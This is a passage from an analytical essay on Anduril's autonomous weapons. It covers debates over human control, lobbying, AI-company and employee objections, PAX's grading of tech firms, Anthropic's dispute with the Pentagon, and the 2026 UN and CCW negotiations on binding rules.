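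This is a good argument for buying a lot of cheap weapons but a weaker one for letting them choose their own targets, because a factory can build a thousand self-flying missiles whether or not a person approves each strike. Luckey argued for autonomy itself at TED, saying that a large war would involve too many machines for each to have an operator and that an enemy can defeat remote control by jamming it. Lonsdale imagined a war in which China had embraced AI weapons while an American still had to "press the button every time it fires".

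Those are serious reasons to delegate some decisions, especially in missile defence, where a person may be too slow. They matter less when a person can choose the target, such as a particular ship in port, before launch. A weapon that then flies to that ship without a radio link is still semi-autonomous. Weapons that don't select their own targets might therefore provide much of the deterrence Brose describes, though probably not all of it.

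Critics worry that China can reason the same way, so each side's weapons give the other a reason to build more. Scott-Stevenson objects to Luckey's vision of the future on these grounds. Brose replies that America's rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway, and he concedes only "a degree" of truth to the claim that the United States must therefore match them. One country's restraint would not stop the race, but that is also an argument for a treaty.

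A related worry is that leaders will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers might die. Brose described the same feature as an advantage of the Fury, which commanders can risk in ways they would never risk a crewed jet. But remotely piloted drones also keep pilots safe, so this objection applies to uncrewed weapons in general, which the campaign does not want to ban. The danger of accidental escalation is more closely related to autonomy. If two automated forces responded to each other within seconds, their commanders might not have time to discover that the first shot was a mistake.

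Douthat also suggested that limits which hold in peacetime might give way in a long war, as they did with poison gas and the bombing of cities. Brose said it would be irresponsible not to fear how these weapons might develop. He added that what people will condone depends on circumstances, and that elected leaders would have to decide. Campaigners could reasonably take that as a reason to agree on the limits before a war begins.

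### Investors and elected officials

Brose holds that a weapons company should have no veto over how the government uses its products. He thinks a company that cannot accept this should refuse the work, and he considers refusing an ethical choice. Luckey made a similar point during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He said that if technology companies set the terms, their executives would have more power over foreign policy than the president (Fortune, 2026).

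Voters' representatives should decide such things, but Anduril tries to influence their decisions. It and Palantir had together spent more than $4 million on lobbying in 2024 by October. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons in which both Luckey and Elon Musk have roles. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reports that the two men's companies could benefit from the study's recommendations. Luckey can hardly leave all responsibility for the policy to the government while he is helping to shape it.

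In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, Schwarz (2025) makes a broader criticism that names Anduril and traces the problem to venture capital. Venture funds usually want their money back within about ten years, and a few big successes have to pay for many failures, with about 6% of deals producing 60% of the returns. Armies buy slowly, so investors who want fast growth have a reason to change how the Pentagon buys weapons and what it believes it needs. Schwarz argues that this rewards companies for overpromising and tolerating mistakes, and that people in war zones suffer some of the harm.

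Her account of the incentives is persuasive and gives buyers a good reason to test Anduril's claims themselves. But it does not show that any particular claim is false, and older arms makers also profit when governments fear a war.

### Objections from AI researchers

Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership in December 2024 to improve defences against drones. Anduril would supply its database of drone threats to train OpenAI's models, which would help the military detect, assess and respond to attacks from the air. OpenAI had restricted military uses of its technology until January 2024.

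Some OpenAI employees objected to the company's deal with Anduril on internal forums, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by the Washington Post. They doubted that OpenAI could limit the work to drones and asked what would stop someone from using the technology against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with an arms maker. Others supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive, that democracies need good technology and that authoritarian states would develop military AI anyway.

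The employees were right to ask about crewed aircraft, because Anduril's Roadrunner-M can intercept some conventional aircraft as well as drones. This does not mean that OpenAI's models have helped to attack any such aircraft. Many of the objections were more about the limits of the agreement than about whether a machine should decide to kill.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Nearly a third (31%) said they would resign or threaten to if their own employer began working on autonomous weapons. The survey is poor evidence of what researchers think now, because only 17% of the people contacted answered any of it, and it predates both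 the full-scale war in Ukraine and Google's removal in 2025 of its pledge to avoid AI weapons.

More recent protests at OpenAI have been about its work for the Pentagon, not its partnership with Anduril. In 2026, 96 employees signed a letter urging the company to keep refusing to let the military use its models for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Gizmodo. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned after the company reached a deal with the Pentagon. The American Bazaar (2026) quotes her saying that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" was one of the lines that "deserved more deliberation".

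## Pressure through company policy and through the United Nations

The OpenAI employees wanted their employer to set a limit that the law does not set. PAX has spent years asking technology companies, including Anduril, to do the same. The campaign also seeks a treaty, which would bind governments and affect Anduril only through them.

### PAX's grades

In 2019 PAX sent a questionnaire to 50 technology companies in 12 countries, and that August it published the results in *Don't be evil?* PAX graded each company on whether it was developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed itself not to contribute to such weapons. Gronlund (2019) lists these criteria in *New Report*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the risks of AI.

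*Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019) reports that seven companies received the top grade, "best practice", while 22 were rated of "medium concern" and 21 of "high concern". Anduril was in the last group, and Gronlund lists its relevant projects as Project Maven and Lattice. Anduril received the grade partly because it did not answer the questionnaire, since "high concern" also covered companies that did relevant military work and did not respond.

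The grade depends less on a company's weapons than one might expect. Amazon, Intel and Microsoft got the same grade as Anduril. General Robotics, an Israeli company that makes a remotely controlled armed robot called Dogo, got "best practice". Its chief executive told PAX that he would not allow lethal autonomous weapons without supervision and a "human final active decision". An arms maker could therefore get the top grade by promising that a person would decide when to fire. Luckey said something very similar in Sydney three years later. If Anduril had put that in a written policy, it would have had a decent case for a better grade.

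A company can also withdraw a written policy. Google was one of the seven, having let its Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees protested, but in 2025 it removed its pledge to avoid AI weapons. PAX had also asked companies to adopt concrete measures for carrying out their pledges, to tell employees what they were working on, and to let them discuss it openly. Those measures make it harder to drop a promise quietly, but management can still drop it publicly.

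Some of the seven also put the restriction in their contracts. VisionLabs, a Russian facial-recognition company, told PAX that its contracts prohibited military use. A company whose customers include banks can do this easily, but Anduril cannot realistically forbid its customers to use its products in war. The nearest equivalent for Anduril would be to build a limit into the product and promise not to remove it in an update. For example, it could make a Bolt-M that cannot strike without an operator's order, whatever settings the army chooses.

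### Does Anduril have a human rights policy?

In June 2026, PAX returned to the subject in a joint study with Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns against surveillance. They found that Anduril appears to have no human rights policy. The company does not appear to have responded publicly.

Anduril has made some commitments on human rights. The *Modern Slavery Policy Statement of Anduril Industries UK Limited* (2026) refers to a code of ethics and to core values that "protect and advance human dignity and human rights". In a companion statement, Anduril UK (2026) adds that the code of conduct is mandatory for employees, advisers and business partners, and that suppliers must pass the same standards down their own supply chains. Both documents are about forced labour and human trafficking, so they could protect workers who make batteries for a drone but do not protect civilians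 whom the drone hits by mistake.

Under the United Nations' 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should consider harm linked to their products as well as harm in their factories. By that standard the criticism seems fair. Anduril could answer it without claiming a veto over foreign policy by publishing which governments it will not sell to, which functions it will not build and what it tells buyers about a weapon's known failures. Publishing what it tells buyers would also have addressed the complaint of the four sailors who accused the company of misguiding the military about its boat software.

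Privacy International's interest in Anduril extends beyond weapons. Its profile of the company, *Dual-use tech*, uses Anduril as an example of technology with both civilian and military uses, and raises concerns about the blurred boundary between the two. The charity also holds answers, apparently Anduril's own, about Lattice on the US border. According to these answers (Privacy International, 2019), the software alerted an operator when it detected a person, vehicle or drone in an area of interest. The operator usually received a few still images, and could dismiss the alert or look at the camera feed before deciding whether to respond. The cameras did not use facial recognition.

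These are clear, brief answers to sensible questions. A similar page about the Bolt-M could explain what the drone does if it loses contact before the strike order, and whether the operator can cancel a dive while the radio still works. An enemy might learn something from the first answer, but hiding the second seems to have little military value.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts. Campaigners would like Anduril to do the same. Anthropic was not opposed to military work in general. In February 2026 its chief executive wrote that it had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified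 networks, and that the military used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which would have forced military contractors to cut ties with it. A federal judge in California blocked most of the measures in March and ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a separate designation that covers certain military systems. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

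After Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI quickly made a deal with the Pentagon without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. One supplier's moral objections have little effect when the customer can go to another. This would also be true of drones, though perhaps less so, because replacing a weapon and retraining its operators takes longer than switching between language models.

Anthropic's limit was also quite narrow. A company can keep its promise about autonomous weapons while its software helps people choose targets, including wrong ones. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

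Luckey sided with the government on who should set the terms. Anduril would find it much harder to do what Anthropic did, because it makes weapons and the Defense Department is among its largest buyers, while Anthropic has plenty of civilian customers. Investors could push for a written policy, but those who bought shares at a price based on rapid growth in arms sales have little reason to ask for one that might lose the company orders. Anduril could more easily accept a rule that also applied to its competitors, which governments would have to make.

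### Who decides in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans blinding lasers, among other things. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Companies have no vote. Even if the members agreed on new binding rules, the rules would apply only to countries that then chose to accept them. The United States could therefore block the rules in Geneva or later decide at home not to accept them.

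A treaty of this kind would not name Anduril. Governments that joined would have to make their own armed forces follow its rules and, depending on the text, stop companies on their territory from making or exporting whatever it prohibited.

Anduril supplies some of the negotiating states. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats listed the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the countries resisting binding rules. The United States and Britain are Anduril customers, but that doesn't show that Anduril influenced either government's position. Russia, which buys nothing from Anduril, did more than anyone to obstruct the talks.

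Campaigners criticise Anduril by name. Peter Asaro, the Stop Killer Robots spokesman who asked about its error rates, told CNN Business that "you don't really know unless you can test the system", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act*. But the Geneva quarrels that Stanciuc describes were between governments, over agendas, observers and legal force. Human Rights Watch used Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as its corporate example for the delegates who met there in March 2026.

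Human Rights Watch also warned that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons. It is doubtful that the memo went that far, because Directive 3000.09, which contains the requirement, was presumably still in force in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it.

### The votes of October and November 2026

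In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly decides by majority, so opponents could not block it, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

The 163 states that voted yes did not necessarily all want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), so at least 33 of the states that voted yes are not on the campaign's list. Still, 130 is about two thirds of the world's countries. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the coalition, told Newsweek that only about a dozen states oppose binding rules.

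The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a dozen opposing states are more than enough to block a decision. Its members met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference to decide whether to begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons and whether those rules should be binding. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which looks after the Geneva Conventions, had asked for binding rules within a year.

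Other governments looked for something in between. France suggested a "hybrid document", partly binding and partly optional, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol. Supporters of strict rules, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Belgium, softened their demands in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared going home with nothing.

Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. According to Stanciuc, the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within international humanitarian law, and experts from their governments have until 2028 to present the results. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the text does not commit them to binding rules, so the outcome could also be optional.

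The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing. They have a point, because drafting an instrument is a more definite task than discussing whether to have one. But the members will presumably need consensus again in 2028, and the deal does not limit the ability of Russia or the United States to refuse. Anduril is unlikely to face a binding rule from the CCW before then and may never face one.

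Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it somewhere else. They did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and with cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States joined neither treaty. A treaty without the United States would leave Anduril free to sell to the Pentagon, but the company might lose buyers in other countries. Textron, an American company, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, partly because it was struggling to get export approval. The comparison is imperfect because Textron was abandoning an old product with few orders left, while armies are eager to buy drones.

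### Three possible rules applied to two weapons

The effect on Anduril would depend heavily on which rule states chose. One possible treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people, another would ban weapons without meaningful human control, and a third would only require armies to follow existing law. The table applies each to the Bolt-M, the backpack drone that dives into its target, and the Roadrunner-M, the interceptor that can fly home. The versions in which software picks the target are hypothetical. Anduril says an operator orders every attack by either weapon.

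| Weapon and who picks the target | Ban on targeting people | Ban on weapons without meaningful human control | Existing law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt-M, operator | Permits | Permits, if the operator has enough time and information | Permits |
| Bolt-M, software looking for soldiers | Forbids | Probably forbids | Permits where it can tell soldiers from civilians |
| Roadrunner-M, operator | Permits | Permits, but may limit how many one person supervises | Permits |
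| Roadrunner-M, software looking for drones and missiles | Permits | Limits where and for how long | Permits |
| Roadrunner-M, software looking for crewed aircraft | Probably forbids | Limits severely or forbids | Permits against military aircraft |

None of the three rules would ban either weapon as Anduril describes it today, even though campaigners treat the company as a leading example of the problem. The Bolt-M is built to kill soldiers, among other things, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover it as long as a person chooses the target. The ban would apply if Anduril later sold an update that let the drone choose people to attack.

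The wording would matter too. If the software looked for military trucks and not for soldiers, Anduril could argue that the drone was targeting vehicles, even though trucks have drivers. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to Edwards, and the words "or in practice" would probably rule out that argument. They would also cover a Roadrunner-M that attacked crewed aircraft autonomously. A version that attacked only drones and missiles would remain legal, provided its software could reliably tell a large drone from a small crewed plane.

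Meaningful human control is harder to apply because it depends on how an army uses the weapon. The same Bolt-M could pass with an unhurried operator and fail with one approving a strike every few seconds. Diving at a target for a few seconds after losing the radio link would hardly make the drone uncontrolled, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But if the drone followed a truck through a town for several minutes without a link and then struck, the operator's decision would be out of date, and a strict version of the rule might forbid the attack.

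A rule that only repeated existing law would change the least. An army could let a Bolt-M find and attack soldiers on its own in a desert with nobody else around, but not in a crowded town if the software often mistook shovels for rifles. Governments that oppose a ban take roughly this position. Its weakness is that it depends on error rates that Anduril does not appear to have published.

Compliance with the first ban would be hard to check. A Bolt-M that waits for an order and one that chooses its own targets could look alike, so an inspector would have to examine the software or the records of who ordered each strike. Armies will not want to show those to foreigners. The experts who report in 2028 will have to decide whether to ask for them anyway or rely on each government's word.
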